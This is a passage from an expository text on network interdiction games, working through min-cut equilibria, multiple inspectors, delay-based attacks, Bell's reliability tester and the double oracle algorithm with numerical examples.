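A larger map also has too many cuts to list, so Ford and Fulkerson's algorithm builds up a flow instead. It repeatedly finds a path with spare capacity and sends as much as possible along it. It can also cancel flow that it sent earlier. Suppose it first sends 2 units along *s*-*a*-*b*-*t*, which fills *s*-*a* and *a*-*b*. It then sends 1 unit along *s*-*b*-*t*, which fills *b*-*t*. The total is 3, and no ordinary path has room left. But the algorithm can reroute the first 2 units to go directly from *a* to *t*, which frees space on *b*-*t* for 2 more units from *s* to *b*.

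The flow is now 2 units along *s*-*a*-*t* and 3 along *s*-*b*-*t*, with nothing on *a*-*b*. The algorithm can still reach *b* from *s*, because *s*-*b* has one unit of spare capacity, but it can reach no other node. The reachable nodes, *s* and *b*, identify the minimum cut.

Dividing by 5 gives the traveller's strategy, which is to take *s*-*a*-*t* with probability 2/5 and *s*-*b*-*t* with probability 3/5. The interdictor inspects *s*-*a* with probability 2/5 and *b*-*t* with probability 3/5.

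To check the equilibrium, let the traveller keep to this strategy while the interdictor tries each arc in turn:

| Arc inspected | Probability that the traveller uses it | Probability of capture |
|---|---|---|
| *s*-*a* | 2/5 | 2/5 × 1/2 = 1/5 |
| *s*-*b* | 3/5 | 3/5 × 1/4 = 3/20 |
| *a*-*b* | 0 | 0 |
| *a*-*t* | 2/5 | 2/5 × 1/5 = 2/25 |
| *b*-*t* | 3/5 | 3/5 × 1/3 = 1/5 |

No arc gives the interdictor more than 1/5. Now let the interdictor keep to the equilibrium strategy while the traveller tries each path:

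- *s*-*a*-*t*: 2/5 × 1/2 = 1/5
- *s*-*b*-*t*: 3/5 × 1/3 = 1/5
- *s*-*a*-*b*-*t*: 2/5 × 1/2 + 3/5 × 1/3 = 2/5

The last path crosses the cut twice, on *s*-*a* and *b*-*t*, so it doubles the risk. The traveller therefore never uses *a*-*b*, even though the interdictor never inspects that arc.

Better equipment helps the interdictor only on some arcs. Raising the detection probability on *a*-*t* from 1/5 to 1/2 would cut that arc's capacity from 5 to 2. The cut {*a*-*t*, *b*-*t*} would then have capacity 5, the same as the existing minimum, so the value of the game would stay at 1/5. Only an improvement beyond 1/2 would raise the value. On *s*-*a*, even a small improvement raises it.

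### Turning the flow back into paths

A flow algorithm returns an amount for each arc, which the traveller has to convert into probabilities for whole paths. The traveller can first delete any flow that goes round in a circle, since it contributes nothing to the amount that reaches *t*. One method is then to follow arcs that carry flow from *s* to *t*, give that path a weight equal to the smallest amount on any of its arcs, and subtract the weight from every arc on the path. Each repetition empties at least one arc, so the traveller never needs more paths than the network has arcs. Dividing the weights by the maximum flow turns them into probabilities.

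The traveller can also choose an arc at random at each node instead of drawing a whole path from a list. Calinescu and colleagues mention this method for routing data packets. The probability of leaving a node by a given arc is that arc's share of the flow leaving the node. As long as the flow contains no cycles, the traveller then uses every arc with the right total probability.

These methods can produce different mixed strategies from the same flow. If every road on the map with 20 stages has a detection probability of 0.3, the traveller can toss a coin once and take either all the left-hand roads or all the right-hand ones. Tossing a new coin at each stage works equally well, because both strategies use every road with probability 1/2. The two roads of any stage form a minimum cut of capacity 2/0.3, so the interdictor can also choose any stage and inspect one of its roads at random, or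 spread the inspections evenly over all 40 roads. The value is 0.15 in every case.

The maximum flow may not be unique either. The five-arc network has only one maximum flow and one minimum cut, so its equilibrium is unique. But if the detection probability on *b*-*t* fell to 1/5, that arc's capacity would be 5, the minimum cut would become {*s*-*a*, *s*-*b*}, and the value would fall to 1/6. The traveller would go to *a* with probability 1/3 and to *b* with probability 2/3. From *a*, the traveller could go straight to *t* every time or detour through *b* up to half the time without changing the risk.

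### Several inspectors on one team

Washburn and Wood also let the interdictor inspect several arcs at once. Nehme notes that a minimum cut still solves this version "under certain conditions". Extending the argument for one inspector gives a sufficient condition.

Suppose the interdictor places *k* inspectors on *k* different arcs, and that one capture is enough. If the traveller keeps to the maximum-flow strategy, each inspector adds at most 1/*M* to the probability of capture, so the team can't exceed *k*/*M*. To reach that figure, the interdictor multiplies the earlier inspection probabilities by *k*:

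*x*(*a*) = *k*/(*p*(*a*)*M*) on every arc of the minimum cut

Every path then crosses at least one arc where the probability of capture is *k*/*M*, and other inspected arcs on the path can only raise the risk. The value is therefore *k*/*M*, provided that no *x*(*a*) exceeds 1, meaning that no arc holds more than 1/*k* of the cut's capacity.

The interdictor must also place exactly *k* inspectors so that each arc is inspected with its intended probability. Nehme proves that this is always possible when the probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and add up to *k*. One practical method is to represent each arc by a segment as long as its probability, lay the segments end to end along a line of length *k*, choose a random point in the first unit, and mark further points at intervals of 1. The interdictor inspects the arcs whose segments contain the points. No segment is longer than 1, so no two points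 fall on the same arc.

For example, a minimum cut might have four arcs with detection probabilities of 1/2, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/4, and capacities of 2, 3, 3 and 4, which total 12. With three inspectors, no arc may have a capacity above 4, so the condition is just met. The inspection probabilities are 1/2, 3/4, 3/4 and 1, and the value of the game is 3/12 = 1/4. The team always inspects the fourth arc and two of the other three. It leaves out the first arc half the time, and the second and third a quarter of the time each.

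With perfect inspection, the condition is only that the team is no larger than the minimum cut. Jain, Conitzer and Tambe, in *Security Scheduling for Real-world Networks*, credit Washburn and Wood with solving that case by spreading the inspectors evenly over the minimum cut. This solution fails when the traveller can choose among destinations of different value.

In the five-arc network, two inspectors are already too many for the formula. It would have the interdictor inspect *b*-*t* with probability 2 × 3/5 = 6/5, which is impossible, so the value must be less than 2/5. Suppose that detections on different arcs are independent. The interdictor's best plan is then to keep one inspector on *b*-*t* permanently and send the other to *s*-*a* with probability 3/4 and to *s*-*b* with probability 1/4. The probabilities of capture are:

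- *s*-*a*-*t*: 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8
- *s*-*b*-*t*: 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 3/8
- *s*-*a*-*b*-*t*: 3/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 1/3 = 7/12

The 1/2 for *s*-*b*-*t* is the probability that at least one of two inspectors on that path succeeds, 1 − (3/4 × 2/3). The traveller can limit the interdictor to 3/8 by taking *s*-*a*-*t* with probability 1/4 and *s*-*b*-*t* with probability 3/4. The second inspector therefore raises the value from 1/5 to 3/8, slightly less than double, and is sometimes placed outside the minimum cut.

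The limit of 1 is easier to handle when every path contains exactly one arc that the interdictor can inspect. Nehme's border checkpoints are an example if the smuggler only has to leave one country and all detectors cost the same. No path then has more than one detector, so the interdictor needs only the probability of a detector at each checkpoint. With 100 checkpoints, that is 100 probabilities, however many ways there are to place the detectors. The interdictor can find them much as the defender in Powell's model divides resources among targets, starting with the checkpoint where the smuggler is most likely to get through. The difference is that no probability can go above 1.

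### When captures on the same path coincide

On a general network, several inspectors can stand on the same path, so the probabilities for single arcs no longer determine the probability of capture. Consider a journey of two stages, each with an upper and a lower road, and two inspectors who catch anyone using a road they are on. Suppose each of the four roads has an inspector half the time. The probabilities along any path then add up to 1, but the probability of capture depends on how the inspectors are placed together. If they always cover both roads of one stage, capture is certain. If each inspector takes a different stage and independently tosses a coin to choose the road, a traveller on any path gets through a quarter of the time. If they always stand either on both upper roads or on both lower roads, a traveller who takes both upper roads gets through half the time. In these last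 two cases, both inspectors are sometimes on the traveller's path, and the sum is too high because it includes those times twice.

Tsai, Yin and colleagues (2010) used this kind of sum in *Urban Security* to make a large game manageable. Their method, RANGER, chooses a probability for each arc as if two captures on the same path could never both occur, then converts these probabilities into placements. They proved it correct under certain assumptions, and Jain, Korzhyk and colleagues showed how badly it can perform when those assumptions fail.

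In one example, three parallel arcs lead from *s* to a target worth 1 to the traveller, and a single arc leads from there to a second target worth 2. There are two inspectors, and each always catches a traveller who uses the arc it inspects. RANGER inspects each parallel arc with probability 3/5 and the last arc with probability 1/5. It calculates that a traveller heading for the second target is caught with probability 3/5 + 1/5 = 4/5.

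But whenever one inspector is on the last arc, the other must be on a parallel arc, so sometimes both will be on the traveller's path. With the inspections spread evenly, the true probability that the traveller meets an inspector is 1/5 + 4/5 × 2/3 = 11/15. (Jain and colleagues give the interdictor's maximum as 3/5, but their general formula for the same network gives 11/15.) The traveller can therefore expect 2 × 4/15 = 8/15, whereas RANGER predicts 2/5. The interdictor's best plan limits the traveller to 4/9.

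If the second target is worth *H* instead of 2, the traveller can expect more than *H*/6 against RANGER's plan. An interdictor who always guards the last arc and puts the other inspector on a random parallel arc limits the traveller to 2/3, so RANGER's error grows without limit as *H* increases.

The errors were large on real maps too. Jain and colleagues ran 30 trials for each type of network, with two inspectors and three targets worth 500 on average. On Mumbai street maps with 45 nodes, RANGER's plan was suboptimal in 90 per cent of the trials, with an average error of 215. On maps with 129 nodes, it was suboptimal in every trial, with an average error of 250.

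Adding the probabilities can mislead even when the target values are equal. In the five-arc network with two inspectors, it would lead the interdictor to keep one inspector on *b*-*t* and send the other to *s*-*a* with probability 7/9 and to *s*-*b* with probability 2/9. The sum gives a capture probability of 7/18, or about 0.389. But a traveller who takes *s*-*b*-*t* is caught with probability only 10/27, or about 0.370, which is below the 0.375 that the interdictor could have guaranteed. The error is small here because the two inspectors are seldom on the same path and seldom both succeed. Addition would be exact if every inspected arc imposed its own penalty, as in a delay model.

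Coinciding captures also make best responses hard to compute. Jain and colleagues prove that both players' best-response problems are NP-hard, even with one origin, one destination and perfect inspection. An interdictor who knows the probability of each path must find the *k* arcs that intercept the most traffic. This problem includes set cover as a special case. Set cover is the problem of deciding whether *k* sets from a given collection can together include every item on a list. Here, each path corresponds to an item, and each arc corresponds to the set of paths that use it.

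For the traveller, the proof uses 3-SAT, a logic puzzle that asks for true-or-false settings of *n* variables that satisfy every condition in a list, where each condition offers three ways to satisfy it. The network has three parallel arcs for each condition and two for each variable, and each arc is labelled with one setting, such as "variable 4 is false". The interdictor picks one of the 2*n* settings at random and inspects every arc with that label. Every path includes at least one setting of each variable, so the probability of capture is at least 1/2. It is exactly 1/2 only if the path never uses both settings of the same variable, and such a path gives a solution to the puzzle.

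The equilibrium of that same game is trivial because an interdictor with two inspectors can catch every traveller by putting one on each of the two arcs for any one variable. The computation is hard only because the interdictor in the proof spreads inspections across the network instead of concentrating them on a minimum cut.

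## What changes when an attack delays the traveller?

A team of interdictors is much easier to analyse when attacks only delay the traveller. Delays add up, so it no longer matters which arcs the team attacks together. On the journey of two stages with two roads each, if the interdictor makes two attacks and hits each of the four roads half the time, a traveller on any path meets one attack on average, however the interdictor coordinates them.

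The expected length of a path therefore depends only on *y*(*a*), the probability that the interdictor attacks arc *a*:

Σ [*T*(*a*) + *P*(*a*)*y*(*a*)], summed over the arcs *a* on the path

where *T*(*a*) is the arc's ordinary length and *P*(*a*) is the delay. As Černý and colleagues point out, the traveller's best response is an ordinary shortest path on a map with these expected lengths. Existing route planners can find it, including those that speed up the search by using the straight-line distance as an underestimate of what remains. Attacks never shorten an arc, so the underestimate stays valid.

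### A tester who fails one road

Bell's two games apply this model to transport networks that lack good failure statistics. Wu notes in *A Game Theory Approach to Evaluating Transport Network Connectivity and Reliability* that failures are rare, so their probabilities are hard to estimate. Historical data on disruptions are lacking for container shipping as well as for roads, which is partly why Achurra-Gonzalez, Angeloudis and colleagues (2018) used an attacker-defender game in *Assessment of systemic vulnerabilities in container shipping networks with consideration of transhipment*.

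In the game that Bell published in 2000, the "evil entity" picks a scenario *j*, which fixes the cost *c*(*a*, *j*) of every arc. If *f*(*a*) is the probability that the traveller uses arc *a* and *q*(*j*) is the probability of scenario *j*, the expected trip cost is

Σ *f*(*a*)*q*(*j*)*c*(*a*, *j*), summed over all arcs and scenarios

A planner can use the result without believing in the evil entity. A traveller who follows the equilibrium strategy has an expected cost no higher than the value of the game, whatever the true probabilities of the scenarios. The guarantee covers floods and burst pipes as well as sabotage, provided they are on the list of scenarios.

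In the 2003 game, the tester fails exactly one arc, so the list consists of the individual arcs. Bell gives two linear programs for fixed costs, only one of which requires a list of every path.

### A compact program for *k* attacks

A program without a list of paths is hardly longer when the interdictor can attack any *k* arcs, as long as every arc costs the same to attack. As in the detection model, the probabilities *f*(*a*) form a flow, this time of exactly one unit. An interdictor who knows *f* gains *P*(*a*)*f*(*a*) by attacking arc *a*, and so attacks the *k* arcs where this gain is largest. The traveller wants to minimise the ordinary expected length plus the *k* largest gains:

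minimise Σ *T*(*a*)*f*(*a*) + *kθ* + Σ *μ*(*a*)

subject to *θ* + *μ*(*a*) ≥ *P*(*a*)*f*(*a*) on every arc, with *f* a flow of one unit from *s* to *t* and no variable negative

The variables *θ* and *μ*(*a*) let the program add up the *k* largest gains without sorting them. The constraints ensure that the total gain of any *k* arcs is at most *kθ* plus the *μ*(*a*) of those arcs, so the program's total is never less than the damage. The two are equal when *θ* is the *k*th largest gain and *μ*(*a*) is the amount by which an arc's gain exceeds *θ*, or zero if it does not. If the gains are 5, 4, 2 and 1 and the interdictor has two attacks, then *θ* = 4, the first arc has *μ* = 1, and the total is 2 × 4 + 1 = 9. With a single attack, *θ* alone is enough.

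For the journey of 20 stages and five attacks, this program has 81 variables, while the payoff table has about 690 billion entries. If every road has length 1 and delay 4, the value can easily be found by hand. The traveller takes each of the two roads at a stage with probability 1/2, so each attack adds an expected delay of 4 × 1/2 = 2, and the value is 20 + 5 × 2 = 30.

The dual program belongs to the interdictor. It has a number *d*(*i*) for each node and the attack probability *y*(*a*) for each arc:

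maximise *d*(*s*) − *d*(*t*)

subject to *d*(*i*) − *d*(*j*) ≤ *T*(*a*) + *P*(*a*)*y*(*a*) on every arc *a* from *i* to *j*, Σ *y*(*a*) ≤ *k*, and 0 ≤ *y*(*a*) ≤ 1

Adding the first constraints along any path shows that *d*(*s*) − *d*(*t*) can't exceed the path's expected length, so its largest possible value is the length of the shortest path. The same program also describes a problem without chance, in which an interdictor openly lengthens each arc by *P*(*a*)*y*(*a*), and lengthening an arc by its full delay uses one unit of the budget *k*. Fulkerson and Harding (1977) studied this kind of problem, with a linear cost for lengthening arcs, in *Maximizing the minimum source-sink path subject to a budget constraint* and showed that it is equivalent to a minimum-cost flow problem with a varying parameter.

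In the traveller's program, that parameter is *θ*. For a fixed *θ*, flow on an arc *a* adds *T*(*a*) per unit to the total, up to *θ*/*P*(*a*) units, and any flow beyond that adds *T*(*a*) + *P*(*a*) per unit. Sending one unit from *s* to *t* with the smallest total is a standard flow problem. The traveller solves it for different values of *θ*, adds *kθ* to each result, and keeps the smallest sum.

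The two interpretations have the same value because they share a program. An interdictor who openly spreads delay in any amounts does as well as one who hides *k* all-or-nothing attacks does on average. The split delay on the two-route map was a small example of this.

### Three routes and two attacks

Suppose that three parallel routes have lengths 10, 12 and 15, that an attack adds 9 to any of them, and that the interdictor attacks two. If the traveller is to use all three, their expected lengths must be equal:

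10 + 9*y*₁ = 12 + 9*y*₂ = 15 + 9*y*₃ = *v*, with *y*₁ + *y*₂ + *y*₃ = 2

Adding the three expressions gives 37 + 18 = 3*v*, so *v* = 55/3, or about 18.33. The attack probabilities are then 25/27, 19/27 and 10/27. The traveller takes each route with probability 1/3, because each attack then adds 9 × 1/3 = 3 to the expected length wherever it falls, and the interdictor has no reason to prefer any pair. The traveller's expected length is 37/3 + 2 × 3 = 55/3, which equals *v*.

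The interdictor still has to turn three probabilities into pairs of attacks. Each pair leaves out one route, so the probability of a pair is the probability of sparing the third:

| Routes attacked | Probability |
|---|---|
| 10 and 12 | 17/27 |
| 10 and 15 | 8/27 |
| 12 and 15 | 2/27 |

Laying segments along a line, the method used to allocate inspectors to a minimum cut, produces the same table. The resulting lottery needs no more sets than the network has arcs.

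If the traveller could see the attacks, the interdictor would do best to attack the two shorter routes, and the traveller would take the third, for a total of 15. If the traveller had to announce a route, the shortest would be best, for a total of 19. When both choices are hidden, the result is much closer to 19, so in this example secrecy helps the interdictor far more than it helps the traveller.

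Each extra attack raises the game's value by less than the one before. The value is 10 with no attacks, 46/3 with one, 55/3 with two and 19 with three. The third adds only 2/3 because the traveller can always take the shortest route and accept the delay, and an interdictor can't delay that route twice.

### Which arcs are critical?

The equilibrium of Bell's 2003 game gives each arc a probability of use and a probability of failure, but neither alone measures how much harm a failure would do. In the three-route example, the attack probabilities range from 10/27 to 25/27, but an attack on any route delays the traveller by the same average of 3. The interdictor attacks the shortest route most often because it would otherwise be the most attractive to the traveller.

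The product *f*(*a*)*y*(*a*), the probability that the arc is attacked and the traveller uses it, is more useful to a planner with a repair budget. When the equilibrium is unique, this is the rate at which the value of the game falls as the delay on that arc shrinks. It is 25/81 for the shortest route and 10/81 for the longest. Cutting the delay from 9 to 8 on the shortest route lowers the value from 18.33 to 18, while the same cut on the longest lowers it only to 18.2.

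Kanturska, Schmoecker and colleagues (2008), in *Improving reliability through multi-path routing and link defence*, applied Bell's approach to an example in London to identify critical links and show the benefit of mixing routes. They also let a defender protect links before the attack and found that the expected benefit depends significantly on how visible the protection is.

### Learning the equilibrium by repetition

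Linear programming needs fixed costs. When costs depend on traffic, for example because of queues, Bell uses the method of successive averages, which imitates two players learning from experience. Wu sets out the steps for the 2000 game. In each round, the traveller finds the shortest path against the tester's average behaviour so far and adds it to the traveller's average. The tester then finds the most damaging scenario against the traveller's new average and adds it to the tester's average. After *k* rounds, the next choice gets a weight of 1/(*k* + 1) and the old average gets a weight of *k*/(*k* + 1).

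Wu reports that the expected trip cost settles quickly in Bell's examples while the strategies settle slowly, possibly because there are several equilibria. The same thing happens on the three-route map, even though its equilibrium is unique. In one run, the traveller starts on the shortest route, the attacks start on the two shorter ones, and ties are broken in favour of shorter routes. After ten rounds, the traveller has used the routes five, two and three times, and the tester has attacked them nine, six and five times. If both players drew their moves from these frequencies, the expected length would be 18.38, very close to the true value of 18.33. But the traveller's frequencies are still far from a third each. A tester who knew them could raise the expected length to 19.1, which is worse for the traveller than always taking the shortest route. A stable average cost is therefore a poor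 signal for stopping, and it is safer to check how much each player could gain by a best response.

According to Wu, Bell had found no proof that the method converges, but also no example in which the trip cost converges slowly. When costs are fixed, the method is what game theorists call fictitious play. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that fictitious play converges to the value of any zero-sum game with finitely many pure strategies.

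### When the second attack on an arc does more, or less, than the first

The compact program allows only one attack per arc, but a second attack on the same arc may matter. A second bomb might destroy a bridge that survived the first, though it would add nothing if the first had already destroyed it. Holzmann and Smith let the length of an arc be any non-decreasing function of the number of attacks on it. For each attack separately, their interdictor chooses the probability that it lands on each arc. The traveller knows these probabilities and the length functions, but not where the attacks landed, and takes the path with the smallest expected length.

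If every attack on an arc adds the same delay, only the expected number of attacks on each arc matters, and a linear program solves the problem. Without the limit of one attack per arc, three attacks on the three-route map would give a value of 64/3 instead of 19, with an average of 34/27 attacks on the shortest route.

Other length functions make the problem NP-hard, even if every arc's function is convex (each attack adds at least as much length as the one before) or every arc's function is concave (each attack adds no more than the one before). Holzmann's dissertation shows that the two cases are hard for different reasons. With convex functions, an optimal plan gives every attack the same probabilities, so that several attacks have a good chance of hitting the same arc, and the hard part is choosing the expected number of attacks on each arc. With concave functions, a linear program finds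 good expected numbers, but assigning them to individual attacks without wasteful overlap is hard.

The proof for the concave case uses the problem of deciding whether a list of numbers can be split into triples with equal sums. Each number becomes a parallel route, and its size sets how likely the interdictor must be to hit that route at least once. Separate draws can achieve all these probabilities only if each route is assigned to a single attack, and finding such an assignment solves the original problem.

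This difficulty comes from drawing each target separately. Suppose two identical roads each close only if two attacks hit them. Separate draws with even odds close a given road a quarter of the time, and no other separate draws do better on both roads. An interdictor who tosses one coin and sends both attacks to the same road closes each road half the time. In the concave case, the lottery with segments on a line achieves the probabilities in the puzzle without solving it. More generally, an interdictor who knows the traveller's flow can find the best set of attacks by going through the arcs in order and recording the best result for each number of attacks used so far. That calculation can also be built into a linear program of moderate size. A simultaneous game therefore remains tractable when the interdictor can use any lottery over sets of attacks. The hardness results apply to interdictors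 who can't coordinate their draws, such as crews who each choose a target alone.

For such interdictors, Holzmann offers three methods:

- For convex functions, a branch-and-bound search divides the possible plans into regions, calculates an upper bound for each, and discards regions that can't contain the best plan.
- For concave functions, a fast heuristic solves the linear program, assigns whole attacks first and spreads the fractions evenly over the rest. It always achieves at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible length.
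- For any functions, a sampling method optimises the plan against a random sample of outcomes.

He tested them on 75 random networks of 10 to 80 nodes with four attacks, and compared them with Knitro, a commercial solver that improves a solution step by step but may not find the best one. With 50 samples, the sampling method finished only three of the 15 smallest problems within two hours, while Knitro took less than 20 seconds on each. The concave heuristic took less than a second on every network and came within about 5 per cent of Knitro's result, far better than its guarantee. Branch-and-bound solved all the convex problems with 10 or 20 nodes and three of the five with 30, but almost none of the larger ones. On one network with 20 nodes, it found a much better plan than Knitro did, with an expected length of 55.84 rather than 26.01.

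### Is a worst-case tester too pessimistic?

The equilibrium is usually a poor guide to which road to take when delays come from ordinary failures rather than an attacker. On the map with routes of 10 and 12 and a delay of 6, the traveller's equilibrium strategy is to split evenly between the roads. Suppose that one of the roads, chosen at random, fails on one day in a hundred. Always taking the short road then gives an average length of 10.03. Splitting evenly would guard against an attacker, but here it only raises the average to 11.03.

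Schmöcker and Fonzone (2015) distinguish a "game against nature" from a game against a demon. The traveller plays against nature when they believe that the likelihood of an incident, such as a natural disaster, doesn't depend on the chosen route. They can then minimise the expected cost, the risk or the possible regret. A game against a demon makes sense for a risk-averse traveller when that likelihood might depend on which routes people use.

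Even against a real enemy, spreading trips over several paths is worthwhile only if the stakes are high enough. The review *Game Theory in Defence Applications* describes it as suitable when travel costs are small relative to the losses from an attack, as they might be for a VIP's escort crossing a city. In the two-route map, suppose an attacker who knows the traveller's habits is active on a fraction *r* of days. Always taking the short road then costs 10 + 6*r* on average and splitting trips evenly costs 11 + 3*r*, so splitting is better only if the attacker is active on more than a third of days. If an attack costs 600 instead of 6, the threshold falls to one day in 300. A planner who can't estimate the probability of failure for each road may therefore still be able to decide whether to mix routes, using only a rough idea of how often attacks happen.

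A planner can also adjust the degree of pessimism. Wu describes a version, attributed to Bell, that rewards the tester for spreading the failures. The probability of each scenario is then proportional to exp(*λC*), where *C* is the expected trip cost in that scenario and *λ* measures pessimism. At *λ* = 0, all scenarios are equally likely, and as *λ* grows, the tester approaches the original worst case. On the two-route map, the traveller takes the short road with probability 1/2 + ln 2/(12*λ), which is about 62 per cent at *λ* = 0.5, and always takes it once *λ* falls below about 0.12. However, somebody has to choose *λ*, and a planner without failure statistics has little to base the choice on.

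The case for using Bell's tester is stronger in network design than in daily routing. A network that does well against the tester has good alternatives to its most important roads. But the tester's failure probabilities aren't forecasts, so a bridge on a flood plain may need strengthening more urgently than the equilibrium suggests.

A storm can close many roads at once, so a tester who fails a single arc isn't pessimistic enough in that respect. In *Attacker-defender models and road network vulnerability*, Bell, Kanturska and colleagues (2008) instead start from a list of predefined scenarios and find the mix of routes that minimises the largest expected loss. A scenario can include any number of closures, and each scenario adds only one constraint to the traveller's linear program when costs are fixed. They applied this approach to central London's road network, using an algorithm that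 works with standard traffic software. Adding testers is a less reliable way to make the test harsher. Szeto, in *Cooperative Game Approaches to Measuring Network Reliability Considering Paradoxes*, reports the criticism that testers who don't cooperate can fail to produce the worst case.

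## How hard is the game when arcs cost different amounts to attack?

The compact linear program for delays works when every attack costs the same. Černý and colleagues drop that condition by giving each arc *a* an attack cost *C*(*a*), as well as its length *T*(*a*) and penalty *P*(*a*). The interdictor can attack any set of arcs whose total cost stays within a budget *B*:

Σ *C*(*a*)*y*(*a*) ≤ *B*, with every *y*(*a*) equal to 0 or 1

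In the test scenarios, for instance, an arc costs more to attack the closer it is to either end of the journey. The interdictor may then have to choose between one expensive target and several cheap ones, which makes the game NP-hard.

### A network with only one path

The proof uses the knapsack problem, a standard NP-hard problem. Given items with weights and values, the task is to choose the most valuable selection whose total weight stays within a limit.

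Černý and colleagues turn each item in a knapsack problem into an arc of length 1 and lay the arcs end to end to form a single path. The item's weight becomes the attack cost, its value becomes the penalty, and the weight limit becomes the budget. The traveller has to use all *n* arcs, so the interdictor looks for the most damaging set that the budget allows, and the value of the game is *n* plus the value of the best knapsack. A fast method for finding equilibria would therefore solve every knapsack problem quickly.

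Suppose the path has three bridges with attack costs of 6, 5 and 5 and penalties of 10, 8 and 8, and the budget is 10. The first bridge has the highest penalty per unit of cost, but attacking it leaves only 4 units, too few to attack either of the others. The best attack is on the other two bridges, which gives a total penalty of 16 and a value of 19.

The traveller in this proof has no decision to make, and neither player needs to randomise. The difficulty comes entirely from the interdictor's decision, so the proof doesn't show whether the game is still hard when the traveller can choose a route.

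*The Mysteries of Security Games* (2016) covers games in which an attacker picks one target while a defender protects any one of a collection of permitted sets of targets. It proves that, for any such collection, an efficient method for either computing zero-sum equilibria or finding the defender's best response yields an efficient method for the other. The theorem applies to a network of parallel routes, where the traveller takes the attacker's role by picking one route and the interdictor takes the defender's role by attacking any set of routes within budget. The interdictor's best response is still a knapsack problem, so the game is NP-hard here too.

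Knapsack problems are among the easier NP-hard problems, however. If the costs, which act as the weights, are whole numbers, a program can go through the items in order and record the best total value for each amount of weight used so far. Its running time grows with the number of items times the weight limit. This method is pseudo-polynomial, meaning it is fast unless the weight limit is a large number.

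This calculation also fits inside the traveller's linear program. Number the arcs from 1 to *m*, and let *W*(*i*, *b*) be the most extra delay that the interdictor can expect from arcs *i* to *m* with *b* units of budget left. The program is:

minimise Σ *T*(*i*)*f*(*i*) + *W*(1, *B*)

subject to *W*(*i*, *b*) ≥ *W*(*i* + 1, *b*) for every *i* and *b*

*W*(*i*, *b*) ≥ *P*(*i*)*f*(*i*) + *W*(*i* + 1, *b* − *C*(*i*)) whenever *C*(*i*) ≤ *b*

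with *W*(*m* + 1, *b*) = 0 and *f* a flow of one unit from origin to destination

One constraint allows for skipping arc *i* and the other for attacking it. For 30,000 arcs and a budget of 6, the program has about 210,000 of these *W* variables, which is large but solvable. With a budget of 6 million dollars and costs exact to the dollar, the program would be too large to solve unless the costs were rounded first. So choosing a route adds no serious difficulty beyond that of the knapsack problem. *Layered Graph Security Games* (2024) proves more generally that if each player's options correspond to paths through a layered graph and the payoff is linear, an equilibrium can be computed in time polynomial in the size of those graphs.

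### What each player has to solve

Finding one player's best response is easier than finding the whole equilibrium. The traveller's best response is still an ordinary shortest path, whatever the attacks cost. It stays easy to find under some extra rules about movement, such as a ban on turns too tight for a lorry, as long as the permitted routes still form a suitable network flow.

Finding the interdictor's best response is a knapsack problem, even when the traveller randomises. Each arc is an item with weight *C*(*a*) and value *P*(*a*)*f*(*a*), the penalty times the probability that the traveller uses the arc. The problem is NP-hard in general, but specialised knapsack software is fast.

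Černý and colleagues' formula for the item value also adds the ordinary length, giving [*T*(*a*) + *P*(*a*)]*f*(*a*). This looks like a slip, since the traveller covers the ordinary length with or without an attack, and their full optimisation program treats it correctly. The extra term can change which attack looks best. Suppose a traveller takes a route of length 10 with probability 0.55 and one of length 15 with probability 0.45, and an attack on either adds 9. An interdictor who can attack only one of them should choose the shorter, for a gain of 4.95 instead of 4.05. Adding the ordinary lengths changes these values to 10.45 and 10.8, which wrongly ranks the longer route first.

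### Three routes with different attack costs

This example uses the three parallel routes from the equal-cost game, with lengths of 10, 12 and 15 and a delay of 9 on each. The short and middle routes each cost 1 to attack, the long one costs 2, and the budget is 2. The interdictor can therefore attack the short and middle routes together or the long route alone. Spending less than the full budget never helps.

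| | Interdictor attacks short and middle | Interdictor attacks long |
|---|---|---|
| Traveller takes the short route | 19 | 10 |
| Traveller takes the middle route | 21 | 12 |
| Traveller takes the long route | 15 | 24 |

The middle route is always 2 longer than the short one, so the traveller never takes it. If the interdictor attacks the two shorter routes with probability *p* and the long route otherwise, the short route has an expected length of 10 + 9*p* and the long one 24 − 9*p*. These are equal at *p* = 7/9, where both are 17. The traveller takes the short and long routes with probability 1/2 each, which averages 17 against either attack. The value of the game is therefore 17, compared with about 18.33 when all three attacks cost 1.

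The obvious way to adapt the compact program is to replace its limit on the number of attacks with the budget constraint:

*y*₁ + *y*₂ + 2*y*₃ ≤ 2, with each *y* between 0 and 1

Making the three expected lengths equal then gives 17.5, with attack probabilities of 5/6, 11/18 and 5/18. But no lottery over attacks within the budget has these probabilities. Attacking the long route uses the whole budget, so the interdictor can't also attack the short one. The probabilities of those two attacks therefore can't add up to more than 1, but here they add up to 10/9. The program reaches 17.5 only by allowing fractional attacks, such as a full attack on the short route and half an attack on the long one.

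A traveller who relied on this program would take the routes with probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The expected length would be 17.5 against either real attack, half a unit longer than necessary. In general, if the interdictor's budget covers an attack on any single arc, allowing fractions can at most double the value. This is because the best fractional attack consists of some whole attacks and at most one partial attack, and the budget covers either the whole attacks or a full attack on the partly attacked arc.

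### The double oracle

Černý and colleagues solve the game with the double oracle algorithm, which starts from a few pure strategies for each player and adds more only as they prove useful. It comes from McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003), in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, who wanted to steer a robot past hidden sensors during games of laser tag. An "oracle" here is any routine that finds a best response. Each round has four steps:

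1. Solve the small game in which each player can use only the strategies on their own list.
2. Find the traveller's best response, among all paths, to the interdictor's equilibrium strategy in the small game.
3. Find the interdictor's best response, among all affordable attacks, to the traveller's equilibrium strategy in the small game.
4. Add these best responses to the lists, unless neither improves on the small game.

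On the three-route map, let the traveller's list start with the short route and the interdictor's with an attack on the long one. The small game then has only one outcome, a length of 10. The traveller cannot improve on the short route, but the interdictor would do better to attack it. Attacking the middle route as well has no downside and makes no difference yet, so suppose the interdictor spends the whole budget and adds the combined attack on the short and middle routes to its list.

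In the second round, the traveller still has only the short route, so the interdictor attacks the two shorter routes every time, which gives a length of 19. The traveller's best response is the long route, which has length 15. With that route on the list, the third small game has the same equilibrium as the full game. Both best responses give 17, so the algorithm stops.

| Round | Length in the small game | After the traveller's best response | After the interdictor's best response | Gap |
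|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 19 | 9 |
| 2 | 19 | 15 | 19 | 4 |
| 3 | 17 | 17 | 17 | 0 |

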